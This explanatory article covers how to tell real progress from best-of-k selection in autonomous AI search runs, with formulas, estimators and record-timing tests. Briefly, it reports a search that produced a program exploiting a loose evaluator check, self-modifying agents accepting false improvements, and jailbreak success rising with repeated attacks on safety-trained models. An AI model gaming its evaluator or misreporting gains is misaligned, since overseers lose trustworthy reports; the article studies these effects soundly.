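# Telling progress apart from best-of-k selection in autonomous search runs

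## Why the best score of a run rises even without learning

In an autonomous search run, an AI agent works on a problem by trial and error, without a person choosing each step. The agent produces a candidate, such as a program, a training recipe, a proof or a design, and an *evaluator*, usually another program, scores it. The system keeps the best candidate so far and the agent tries again, perhaps a hundred to ten thousand times. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve made the method known with new results in mathematics, and since the spring of 2026 many people have run such searches overnight on a single graphics card.

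The usual report of a run plots the best score so far against the number of attempts. This line would probably rise even if the agent learned nothing, because the best of a hundred attempts tends to beat the best of ten. It is natural, though, to read the rise as the agent getting better at its job.

### One run, step by step

The simplest well-known example is *autoresearch*, a code repository that Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026. Three of its files matter. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, and it stays fixed. The second, train.py, contains a small language model and its training code. The third contains plain-language instructions that the human writes for the agent.

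The agent edits train.py, say by halving the batch size or adding a layer. The script then trains the model for five minutes and measures its validation loss, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text it did not train on. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the edit stays and the next edit builds on it. Otherwise, the agent reverts it. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 in a night. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) traces a large family of later tools to this pattern of modifying, verifying, keeping or discarding, and repeating.

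A *draw* is one candidate produced and scored, so each five-minute experiment is one draw. The *running best* is the highest score among all draws so far (for a loss, the lowest). The *harness* is the set of fixed rules that decide which earlier candidates the model sees and how it uses the budget. Autoresearch has about the simplest harness possible, in which the model always edits the current best. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more general version as its baseline. The model writes N variants of the best program so far, the evaluator scores all of them, and the highest scorer in the whole history becomes the next parent. Autoresearch is roughly the case N = 1.

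Most experiments in a search run fail to improve the score. The repository's chart, which Tan reproduces in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that the loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9773 in one session of 89 experiments, and from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in another of 126. The longer session began by applying changes found in an earlier one, so the two are not independent attempts. Karpathy then left the agent running on a somewhat larger model for two days. According to VentureBeat, it tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped.

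### The same curve from a die

Roll a die repeatedly and write down the highest number so far. Suppose the rolls are 3, 2, 5, 1, 4, 5, 2, 6, 1, 3. The running best is then 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, which has two jumps, some flat stretches and no dips. It cannot dip, since a new roll either beats the old maximum or leaves it alone. Over many repetitions, the averages come out like this:

| Rolls | Average of the highest roll | Chance of at least one six |
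|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 17% |
| 10 | 5.82 | 84% |
| 100 | 6.00 | a miss about once in 83 million |

Each roll of a die averages 3.5, whether it is the first or the hundredth. The average best score rises from 3.5 to 6 only because it is the maximum of more rolls. This maximum, the highest score among k draws, is called *best-of-k*.

Sampling from a language model can work like rolling the die. In *independent sampling*, the model writes each candidate from the task description without seeing earlier candidates or scores, so draw 100 comes from the same distribution as draw 1. The running best again rises quickly at first, then stays flat with an occasional jump. Real scores seldom have a maximum as easy to reach as a six, so the running best often keeps rising slowly for a long time, at a rate that depends on the distribution.

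The best score does not always rise. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) reports a run in which Autoresearch started from a training script that the paper's own team of agents had already improved. Autoresearch ran 100 experiments and accepted none, while the team of agents, continuing from the same script, found seven further improvements. The best score stays flat when the starting point is already better than almost anything an agent is likely to draw. A rising curve therefore shows only that the starting point was not yet at the limit of what the agent could hit by trying or, with a noisy evaluator, that some score came out lucky, which is much weaker than what people usually conclude from it.

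### Two claims in one curve

People tend to interpret a rising curve as a sign of two different things. *Real gain* means that the selected candidate is truly better than the baseline, however the agent found it. *Search progress* means that later draws come from a better distribution than earlier ones because of what the search has found.

Karpathy has claimed that autoresearch both makes real progress and learns as it runs. When a user asked whether the drop in loss amounted to much, he called the improvements "real and substantial gains", and he had decent evidence. Applied together to a larger model, the 20 or so changes cut the time needed to train to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%. The agent had tuned a different, smaller model, so this was a fresh test of the changes as a set. Critics said that autoresearch was a rediscovery of AutoML, the older practice of automated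 tuning, which often relies on random variation. Karpathy replied, as Kahn reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026), that the agent was a language model "learning from previous experiments". The 11% speed-up doesn't show whether the agent learned, because an agent with good general knowledge and no memory might have achieved the same result by making 700 sensible guesses and keeping the ones that worked.

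The best score of a run can reflect a real gain even when no attempt builds on an earlier one. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly wrote programs to solve a mathematical problem, without feedback, and the best result within a $20 budget was kept. One problem was to lower the bound in an uncertainty inequality from analysis. AlphaEvolve had lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and blind sampling also reached 0.3521. Another was to place points so that the ratio of their largest to smallest distance is as small as possible. Blind sampling scored 12.88923 and AlphaEvolve 12.88926, where lower is better. The model's training data ended months before AlphaEvolve came out, so it was not repeating AlphaEvolve's answers. A program can compute these bounds directly, so the gains were not due to measurement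 noise either.

A run that learns can also end with a lower best score than one that doesn't. Suppose an agent's average score climbs evenly from 50 to 58 over 100 draws, and individual scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of about one point. Its best draw usually lands a little above 59. If blind sampling has a constant average of 50 and normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of five points, its best of 100 draws averages about 62.5. The agent's scores vary less because it stays close to what already works, and the wider spread of blind sampling produces a higher maximum.

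Published results come close to this but don't quite match it. Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs from earlier ones, $20 to work on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the maximum number of equal spheres that can all touch a central one. It reached 402, while blind sampling reached 438 on the same budget. But this was a single ShinkaEvolve run, and only its final score was published, so we don't know whether it improved steadily. *AutoAssumption* (2026) does show how scores changed during the search. Its method searched for compression algorithms for language models by changing one assumption per step, and its score on a long-context test rose at almost every step, finishing at 79.3. Two rivals that edit code directly, OpenEvolve and AIDE, jumped to about 76 after two algorithms, gained little afterwards, and finished at 79.7 and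 78.5. These scores are averages of three repeats, and neither rival sampled blindly, but in this comparison the steadiness of a method's improvement did not predict its final score.

Search progress does not require the agent to learn anything. Autoresearch applies each new edit to the best script so far. Even if the edits were random, later scripts would still tend to be better than earlier ones, because they inherit every change that was kept. Evidence of search progress is therefore evidence about the agent and the harness together. To credit the agent, one has to show that its use of the history adds to this progress.

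### True differences and measurement noise

So far a score has meant the quality of a candidate. For mathematical bounds that is right. For a trained model it is only approximately right, because training starts from random numbers and the same script gives a slightly different loss each time. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, write one measurement of a candidate *a* as

$$\text{score}(a) = F(a) + \varepsilon,$$

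where F(a) is the true score, which nobody observes, and ε is an error that averages zero. Scores in a run can then differ for two reasons: the candidates differ in F, or the errors differ. Picking the highest score selects for both at once. Whatever the selection gains in F is real and will still be there tomorrow. Whatever it gains in ε vanishes at the next measurement, and so a noisy winner tends to shrink when someone scores it again.

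The die is the extreme case, in which every candidate is equally good and all the spread in scores is error. A six is obviously not evidence of a better die. A lucky score from a training script is much easier to mistake for an improvement, because each change comes with a plausible reason to expect it to help.

A keep-if-better rule accepts a change that does nothing half the time if the loop runs the old and new versions once each, with independent normal errors of the same size and no safety margin, because either version is equally likely to score better. When Zanolini and Le tried this on training runs of one small model on one machine, the check accepted a renamed variable 8 times in 20. Autoresearch is somewhat stricter because it compares each new loss with the stored loss of the current best, so a lucky score makes every later change harder to accept. Even so, one of the kept improvements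 in Karpathy's chart changed the random seed from 42 to 137, and another added a 5% warmup to the learning rate. In the later 126-experiment session, the seed did not help and the warmup did not reproduce.

The speed-up on the larger model is good evidence that autoresearch's 20 changes were not just noise as a group, though it doesn't show that each one helped. Other loops have done worse. *PACE* (2026) examined agents that modify themselves and keep any change that raises their measured accuracy. The agents accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run on average, and a check without sampling randomness classed 72–100% of these as false improvements. Despite the recorded improvements, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) lost 4.9 points of true accuracy on held-out questions (give or take 3.0), while the largest of the three (3 billion) had no net loss.

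The obvious defence is to measure the noise before believing any gain. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that runs an unchanged baseline under several random seeds and credits an improvement only if it exceeds the variation among them. Gao and colleagues have their agents confirm any gain inside the noise band on a second seed before adopting it. Averaging over repeated runs also helps, but slowly. With m runs on each side and the same error σ in every run, the error in the comparison is σ√(2/m), so halving it takes four times as many runs. On a fixed budget, repeating runs leaves fewer for new ideas, which is presumably why so many loops run each idea only once.

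### What depends on the answer

Prime Intellect had two agents compete to reduce the number of training steps a model needs to reach a target loss. They used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and the best result was 2,930 steps against a human baseline of 2,990. Whether to pay for another 10,000 runs depends on whether the search is making progress, which the curve of best scores so far may not show. If the draws come from a fixed distribution, each further batch improves the best score less than the one before (for most distributions), the decline is roughly predictable, and there is no reason to run the draws one after another. Gideoni and colleagues' baselines took one to three hours per mathematical problem where ShinkaEvolve took about ten, mostly because the baselines run easily in parallel. If the search is making progress, the late draws are the valuable ones, and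 stopping early loses them.

Telling progress apart from selection also matters for judging AI agents as researchers. Kahn's article compared autoresearch to the old idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the gains compound, but noted that Karpathy's experiment "wasn't quite this". Such compounding requires agents that build on their earlier findings. A real gain from 700 attempts is useful to whoever trains the model, but agents could produce it without that ability. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluations start the agent from scratch on each new problem, so they leave it unclear whether agents carry insights forward. The paper compared persistent and reset copies of the same agents under the same time budget, and all five agents found stronger solutions sooner when they kept their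 state. This comparison provides some evidence of cumulative work, at least across related tasks.

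## The expected best of k independent draws

To tell whether a run of 200 draws made progress, we need to know how well the same model would have done with 200 independent attempts at the same task. We can calculate the expected best score of those attempts if we know the distribution of scores. If we don't, a log of independent draws is often enough for a decent estimate.

### From one draw to the best of k

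Let F(x) be the probability that one draw scores x or less. (This F describes measured scores, errors included, and has nothing to do with the true score F(a) of a single candidate.) The best of k draws is at most x only if all k draws are at most x. When the draws are independent their probabilities multiply, so

$$P(\text{best of } k \le x) = F(x)^k.$$

For the die, F(5) is 5/6, and 1 − (5/6)¹⁰ is the 84% chance of a six in ten rolls.

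Differentiating F(x)ᵏ gives the density of the best score, k·f(x)·F(x)ᵏ⁻¹, where f and F are the density and cumulative distribution function of one draw. The factor k counts the draws that could be the best, f(x) is the density of that draw at x, and F(x)ᵏ⁻¹ is the probability that the other k − 1 draws fall below x. The expected best is the average of x under this density. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derives this expectation as a way to compare neural network architectures by the best of n training runs.

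If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best is μ + σaₖ, where aₖ depends only on k:

| Draws k | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

The common approximation √(2 ln k) is too high by about half a standard deviation at these sizes. The normal quantile at (k − 0.375)/(k + 0.25) is more accurate. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found it accurate to within 0.03.

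These are averages, and single runs vary around them. The best of 100 normal draws has a standard deviation of about 0.43σ, so two blind runs of 100 draws can easily finish 0.5σ apart, about twice the 0.24σ that another 100 draws would add on average. The variation is also skewed upward. In simulations of normal scores, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) finds that from about 32 draws on, the best score closely follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail.

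The normal formula can work well on real scores. Wang and colleagues ran about 100 independent agents on each of 12 long tasks. Each draw was a whole session, usually 12 hours long, scored by the agent's best verified submission. On a graph node-classification task, sessions averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts 70.3 for the best of ten and 81.7 for the best of 100, and the measured values were 69.1 and 81.5.

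### Bounded and heavy-tailed scores

Other distributions give quite different curves. Roughly speaking, the best of k draws lies near the score that one draw in k exceeds. Going from 10 draws to 100 to 1,000 therefore moves the best from around the 90th percentile of single draws to the 99th and then the 99.9th, and the curve depends on how far apart these percentiles are. Here is the expected best for four distributions, again in standard deviations above the mean:

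| Draws k | Uniform (hard ceiling) | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 3 (heavy tail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.91 |

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best is k/(k + 1), so drawing ten times as many scores shrinks its distance from 1 to about a tenth of what it was. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected best is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and every tenfold increase in k adds about 2.3. For a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, every tenfold increase in k roughly doubles the expected best.

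Many papers plot the number of draws on a logarithmic axis. On that axis, the uniform curve flattens almost at once, the normal curve bends slightly, the exponential curve is very nearly straight, and the Pareto curve turns upwards. None of the four involves any learning. Blind sampling therefore produces a steady rise when the upper tail is roughly exponential, and a heavy tail could produce even an accelerating rise.

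Even when scores have a ceiling, the curve can take many draws to flatten. For scores with a maximum of 1, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) assumes that the chance of landing within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). The gap between the best of k draws and the maximum then shrinks as k^(−κ). With κ = 1, as for uniform scores, ten times the draws cut the gap by nine tenths. With κ = 0.1 they cut it by only a fifth, and the curve can look like steady improvement over several orders of magnitude in k.

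In Wang and colleagues' data, the normal formula overestimates the best of 100 agents on some tasks and underestimates it on others. On one GPU programming task, scores clustered just below a ceiling near 12, so the formula predicts 15.5, but the measured best was 11.8. On an advert-placement puzzle, a long lower tail of failed sessions inflated the standard deviation, and the formula predicts 106.9 on a scale with a maximum of 100. The measured best was 77.3. On a task that involved formalising a mathematical proof, most agents scored close to zero but a few did much better, and the best of 100 reached 19.0 against a prediction of 14.8.

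Sometimes the heavy tail comes from a fault in the evaluator. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran an evolutionary search method 40 times on a transaction-scheduling problem. The expected score was 4,766 for one run and 21,277 for the best of 40. In two of the 40 runs, the search produced a program that scheduled one transaction out of 100 and skipped the rest. The evaluator's validity check allows this. Ten runs chosen at random from the 40 would include at least one of these two 44% of the time.

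### Estimating the curve from logged draws

In practice nobody knows F. The expected best of 50 could be found directly by making 50 draws, noting the maximum, and repeating this many times, but that takes a lot of compute. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) showed that it can be estimated from a single log. The paper deals with hyperparameter tuning, where researchers train a model under many random settings and usually report only the best result. In one comparison, two models each had 50 random trials on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected best accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and a convolutional network had the higher one for larger budgets, a a crossover that would have been hidden if only each model's best result had been reported.

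The simplest good estimator averages the highest score in each possible subset of k draws from the n in the log. Each subset is a fair best-of-k experiment, so the average has the right expected value.

There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the scores from lowest, x₍₁₎, to highest, x₍ₙ₎. The i-th smallest score is the maximum of a subset when the subset contains it together with k − 1 of the i − 1 scores below it, so the estimate is

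$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, x_{(i)}.$$

Wang and colleagues work through five runs that scored 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. For k = 2 there are ten pairs. The 9 is the higher score in four of them, the 7 in three, the 5 in two, the 4 in one and the 2 in none:

$$\frac{4\cdot 9 + 3\cdot 7 + 2\cdot 5 + 1\cdot 4}{10} = 7.1.$$

For the same five scores, the expected best is 5.4 for one draw (the mean), 8.0 for three, 8.6 for four and 9 for all five. If lower scores are better, as with a validation loss, one negates the scores, applies the formula and negates the result. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) does this for proof length, where shorter is better.

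With thousands of draws, the binomial coefficients overflow, so *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) cancels their common factors first. Equivalently, the top score gets a weight of k/n, and each step down from rank i to rank i − 1 multiplies the weight by (i − k)/(i − 1). In the example, the 9 has weight 2/5 and the 7 has weight 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10.

### Pass@k

Some tasks have no scale of scores, because a proof checks or it doesn't. Papers on code and mathematics then report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. From a log of n attempts with c successes, the usual estimate is

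$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where the fraction is the share of subsets that contain only failures.

This is the subset estimator with success scored as 1 and failure as 0. The maximum of a subset is 1 unless every member failed, so the average of the maxima is the fraction of subsets with at least one success. With five attempts, two successes and k = 2, three of the ten pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 0.7. The weights from the earlier example give the same answer, 4/10 + 3/10.

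Pass@k also applies to graded scores, since any pass mark turns them into passes and failures. For scores between 0 and 1, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the expected best of k as pass@k averaged over all possible pass marks. The useful pass mark for judging a search run is the run's own best score.

### Sampling with replacement

*Show Your Work* used a *plug-in* estimator instead of subsets. This estimator treats the log as if it were the whole distribution, so F(x) is the share of logged scores at or below x, and F(x)ᵏ is the probability that the best of k draws is at or below x. This is the same as drawing k scores from the log with replacement, so the same score can come up twice.

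Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that this estimator is too low on average whenever k is above 1 and scores vary. It draws with replacement, so it can pick the same score more than once and miss the top one. With n scores, k draws miss the top score with probability (1 − 1/n)ᵏ, which is about 37% when k = n and n is large. For the scores 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the plug-in estimate at k = 2 is 6.76, while the estimate from the subsets is 7.1. At k = 5, the two estimates are 8.18 and 9.

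The bias can reverse a comparison. Tang and colleagues fitted smooth distributions to real tuning results and simulated logs of 25 trials from them, so they knew the true curves. For k between 20 and 25, the plug-in curve on average ranked a simple network above a recurrent one, although the recurrent one was actually better. They also tested the bootstrap, which resamples the log many times to get a confidence interval. With logs of 50 trials, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true expected best only about 70% of the time by k = 20. Resampling never produces a score above the best one in the log, and scores in that range matter most for estimating a maximum.

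A year later, several of the original authors defended the plug-in estimator in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They accepted that it is biased but pointed out that the subset estimator varies more from one log to the next. In a simulation with 30 draws, the plug-in estimator had the smaller mean squared error. They then took 100 real tuning trials for each of two models, one of which was better at every budget, and repeatedly drew small logs of 15 to 30 trials. The subset estimator led to the wrong choice of model more often, so they recommended the plug-in estimator.

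That test compared the models at k = n, where the subset estimator is at its worst because its estimate is just the highest score in the log. It also compared two estimates with the same kind of bias, which partly cancels. When a search run is compared with independent sampling, the bias affects only the baseline, because the run's best score is an actual maximum and not an estimate. A baseline that is too low makes a run look like progress when it isn't. The subset estimator seems safer for this purpose, provided the log is much longer than k.

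The weights determine how much longer than k the log should be. The top score in the log has weight k/n. With 100 draws and k = 10, that is 10%, and a few dozen scores share the rest. At k = 50, the top score has 50% of the weight and the next about 25%, so the estimate depends mostly on a handful of draws. At k = 100, the estimate is just the top score. This weakness affects the figures above for the best of 100 agents, because the logs held only about 100 sessions per task. Another hundred sessions might have given a noticeably different number.

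*Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) gives confidence bands that are exact in small samples, require no assumption about the distribution's shape, and hold for all k at once. It also recommends the median best of k over the mean. The median is the score x at which F(x)ᵏ = ½, so it depends on a single quantile of F, whereas the mean depends on the whole upper tail, including scores higher than any in the log.

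### Beyond the number of draws in the log

The subset estimator only works up to k = n, since a log of 100 draws has no subsets of 200. *Show Your Work* made no claims beyond that point. The plug-in formula still gives a value for larger k, but as k grows, that value only approaches the best score already in the log. Any estimate above that score requires an assumption about scores outside the log.

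The best-tested assumptions concern pass@k over many problems. On a single problem, where each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the failure rate (1 − p)ᵏ falls exponentially with k. Earlier studies of repeated sampling found a much slower power law across whole benchmarks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. Each problem follows its own exponential, but problems differ in p, and those with tiny p account for most of the failures that remain at large k. If the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls as k^(−b). If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1).

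They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts that attackers had repeatedly tried on several safety-trained models. One model, Llama 3 8B, had shown no power law. Attackers had broken it on every prompt within the sampling budget, so there were no nearly impossible prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate. The power law is another smooth curve that independent attempts produce, over several orders of magnitude in k, without any learning.

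Based on this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues forecast pass@k from the success rates of individual problems. They fit a distribution to those rates and compute pass@k from it, rather than extending the pass@k curve. On synthetic data where the true exponent b was known, this cut the relative error in the estimate of b by about a factor of ten.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, examined further why extrapolating the curve fails. The usual method fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes. But the estimates at different k come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and their variances differ. The curve at the small values of k that are practical to test may also follow a term that becomes negligible as k grows. In tests, the straight line often predicted success rates above 100%. The researchers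 instead assumed that p follows a beta distribution across problems, fitted it directly to the counts of successes and attempts, and allocated more attempts to the hardest problems. Their forecasts were closer than those of the older methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. The method still assumes fresh attempts with a fixed p, which excludes agents that learn from feedback, and the true distribution of p need not be a beta.

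A search run usually has only one problem, so one cannot draw on a population of problems and has to extrapolate the upper tail of a single distribution of scores. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) shows two cases where this looks feasible. It used a reward model to score 5,000 continuations of partial solutions to a mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the top part closely matched the tail of a normal distribution, so one can fit that part alone and extend it.

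Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers a more general method, which is to fit a standard family of curves to the scores above a high threshold. A shape parameter is negative for tails with a ceiling, zero for normal and exponential tails, and positive for heavy tails. The difficulty, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, is that these estimators use only a small part of the sample. A lower threshold lets in more scores, but *Best-of-Tails* warns that some of them then come from the body of the distribution, where the tail approximation fails.

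When the true shape is zero, the standard error of the shape parameter is roughly 1/√m, where m is the number of scores above the threshold. With the top ten of 100 draws, the standard error is about 0.3, so the fit can't distinguish an exponential tail (shape 0) from the Pareto tail in the table above (shape 1/3). The expected best of 1,000 draws is 6.5 standard deviations above the mean for the exponential tail and 13.9 for the Pareto tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) recommends checking that the curve fits the scores above the threshold and that the estimated shape stays about the same when the threshold changes. These checks catch some bad fits, but they don't remove the uncertainty from having only ten data points.

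### A worked verdict

Suppose a search run of 200 draws is over, and someone then makes 1,000 independent draws to judge it, using the same model, task description, starting program and evaluator. The independent draws have to be newly generated, because picks from the run's log would already contain whatever the search had found. *EvoFlux* (2026), which evolves workflows for small agents, compares its search with random picks from the search's own candidates, and notes that this comparison does not cover independently generated candidates.

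If the 1,000 scores look roughly normal, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, the expected best of 200 is 50 + 2.75 × 5, or about 63.7. We can find the probability that 200 independent draws reach the run's best score by counting how many of the 1,000 reach it and applying the pass@k formula with k = 200. The table gives this probability for three possible results of the run. The intervals come from the exact binomial interval for the share of draws that reach the score, and the last column assumes that the normal distribution holds throughout the upper tail.

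| Run's best score | Independent draws that reach it, out of 1,000 | Chance that the best of 200 reaches it | 95% interval | Chance under the normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 5 | 67% | 28–90% | 61% |
| 65 | 1 | 20% | 0.5–67% | 24% |
| 68 | 0 | 0% | 0–52% | 3% |

A run that ends at 63 is not evidence of search progress, because blind sampling would probably have done as well. A run that ends at 65 is slightly better than expected from chance, but the estimate depends on a single draw out of 1,000, and the interval is too wide to be very useful.

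The normal fit makes the score of 68 look significant at the usual 5% level, but only by extrapolating into a part of the tail where there are no data. A simpler calculation needs no assumption about the distribution. If the run's 200 draws were no different from the 1,000 independent ones, each of the 1,200 scores would be equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the highest falls in the run is 200/1,200, or one in six. Lowering that chance to one in twenty would take 3,800 independent draws instead of 1,000, or about 13 days on one machine at autoresearch's five minutes per draw.

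Using more of the run's log takes much less compute. If the run's three best scores all beat every one of the 1,000 independent draws, the probability of that result under blind sampling is (200 × 199 × 198)/(1,200 × 1,199 × 1,198), less than half a percent, provided one chose to compare the top three before looking at the scores.

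## What the timing of the best result shows

Comparing a run with 1,000 fresh draws takes a lot of compute, and readers of a published run often have only its log. The log also records the order of the scores, which readers can use without making new draws. If a search made progress, its good scores should come later than they would by chance.

Here, "by chance" means that the draws are *exchangeable*, that is, every ordering of them is equally likely, so their order carries no information. Independent sampling produces exchangeable draws, and so does a noisy evaluator that repeatedly scores an unchanged script. The timing baseline follows from exchangeability alone and needs no assumption about the distribution of scores, so it is much easier to use than the expected best of k.

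### Where the best falls by chance

If a run consists of n exchangeable draws with no ties, each draw has a 1/n chance of being the best, so the best result falls in the second half of the run half the time.

A *record* is a draw that beats every earlier draw in its run, so each jump in the running best is a record. Draw i is a record if it is the highest of the first i draws. Each of those is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/i. The first draw is always a record, the second is one half the time, and the hundredth is one 1% of the time. The expected number of records is the sum of these probabilities:

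$$E[R_n] = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.577.$$

Whether draw i beats all the earlier draws doesn't depend on how the earlier draws are ordered. The record events are therefore independent, as Alfréd Rényi proved in 1962, and the variance of the number of records is the sum of (1/i)(1 − 1/i).

| Draws n | Expected records | Standard deviation | Expected records in the second half |
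|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 1.88 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 2.42 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 2.85 | 0.69 |

Karpathy's chart shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. Exchangeable draws would set 5.0 records on average, and 15 or more in about one run out of 90,000. If all 15 were strict records, measurement noise among equally good scripts can't explain them.

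*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Its system, AiScientist, worked for 23 hours on a text-classification contest and improved its best validation score 18 times in 74 experiment cycles. Selection alone would produce 4.9 improvements on average, and would produce 18 less than once in ten million runs. The run was chosen as a showcase, but picking the luckiest of a hundred or so runs would not produce 18 improvements.

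We can learn little about the agent from either count, because even random edits to the best script so far would produce far more than five records if a reasonable share of them helped.

### Testing several runs

The simplest timing statistic is the relative *time-to-best*, the share of the run that has passed when the final best result first appears. For exchangeable draws it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29. The average over m runs has a standard error of 0.29/√m. With 12 runs this is exactly 1/12, or 0.083. If the best result appears on average 67% of the way through, then

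$$z = \frac{0.67 - 0.50}{0.083} \approx 2.0,$$

which is just about significant at the usual 5% level. The runs don't need to have the same length or the same task, because each one has the same baseline.

The timing of the best result in a single run is weak evidence of progress. Without any progress, the best still falls in the last tenth of the run 10% of the time, and the time-to-best can be anything from 0 to 1. Even with 12 runs, only large effects are detectable. Suppose every draw in the second half of a run is as good as the better of two draws from the first half. This is real progress, equivalent to 50 extra draws in a run of 100. The best then falls in the second half two thirds of the time instead of half the time, and the mean time-to-best rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 90 runs.

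Part of the reason is that time-to-best uses the position of only one draw per run. In 1954 the statisticians Foster and Stuart proposed a test that subtracts the number of new lows from the number of new highs. The difference averages zero for exchangeable draws. A rising average produces many new highs and few new lows, whereas a run has many of both if the agent only takes more risks and its scores spread out.

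A permutation test can use every score. Before looking at the log, the analyst chooses a statistic, such as the rank correlation between score and draw number. The analyst then computes it for the actual order, shuffles the scores a few thousand times, and counts how often a shuffled log gives a value at least as high. Tied scores don't invalidate the test, because every shuffled log contains the same ties.

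The difference can be large. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, had agents improve a fixed language model by repeatedly writing training data for it. On a mathematics benchmark, the first eight valid attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 scored at most 15%. The ninth scored 55%, the tenth 55.83%, and the later ones stayed between 47.5% and 55.83%. The best therefore first appeared at the tenth of a dozen or more attempts, which is unremarkable. But if the order were random, the eight lowest scores would come first about once in 500 runs of 12 attempts, and less often in longer runs. (This split is one that I would only have looked for after seeing the scores, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.)

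### What moves the best without any progress

If a run stops as soon as it reaches a target, its last draw is always its best, so its time-to-best is 1 even for blind sampling. Stopping after a plateau lowers time-to-best instead. If every run ends after 20 draws without a new best, exchangeable draws have a mean time-to-best of a little under 0.4, so an average of 0.5 would already be weak evidence of progress. Fixing the number of draws in advance avoids both biases.

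Meng and colleagues let their agents decide when to stop, within limits of 16 hours and $500. They ran each of four agents once on each of six benchmarks, and the 24 runs had between 2 and 15 valid attempts, with a median of 4.5. In 14 runs a later attempt beat the first, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign that agents can already improve their strategies from feedback. But if the attempts in each run came in random order, a later one would beat the first in between 16 and 20 of the 24 runs. The 14 runs are therefore no evidence of learning, although the comparison is rough, because the agents' stopping decisions probably depended on their scores and because a tie counts in favour of the first attempt.

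Meng and colleagues' other headline number has a similar problem. Of the 23 runs that continued after first reaching their best score, 18 ended with an attempt below it and 5 ended level with it. They conclude that agents don't consistently turn feedback into improvement. This may well be true, but no run can end above its own best score. Without ties, all 23 would have ended below their best, however much the agents had learned before reaching it.

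Ties matter most when scores have a ceiling that the agent can reach. Time-to-best is then the number of the first draw to hit the ceiling. If 5% of independent draws hit it, this happens around draw 20 on average, so a run of 100 draws looks as if it peaked early. Breaking ties at random makes the best result equally likely to fall anywhere in the run.

Clock time can also mislead. Chen and colleagues plot the share of AiScientist's runs that had reached their final best score by each hour of a 24-hour budget, across 22 machine-learning contests with three runs each. Many runs reached that score late, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these runs needed refinement late in the budget. The two rival systems, AIDE and OpenAI's Codex, mostly levelled off earlier.

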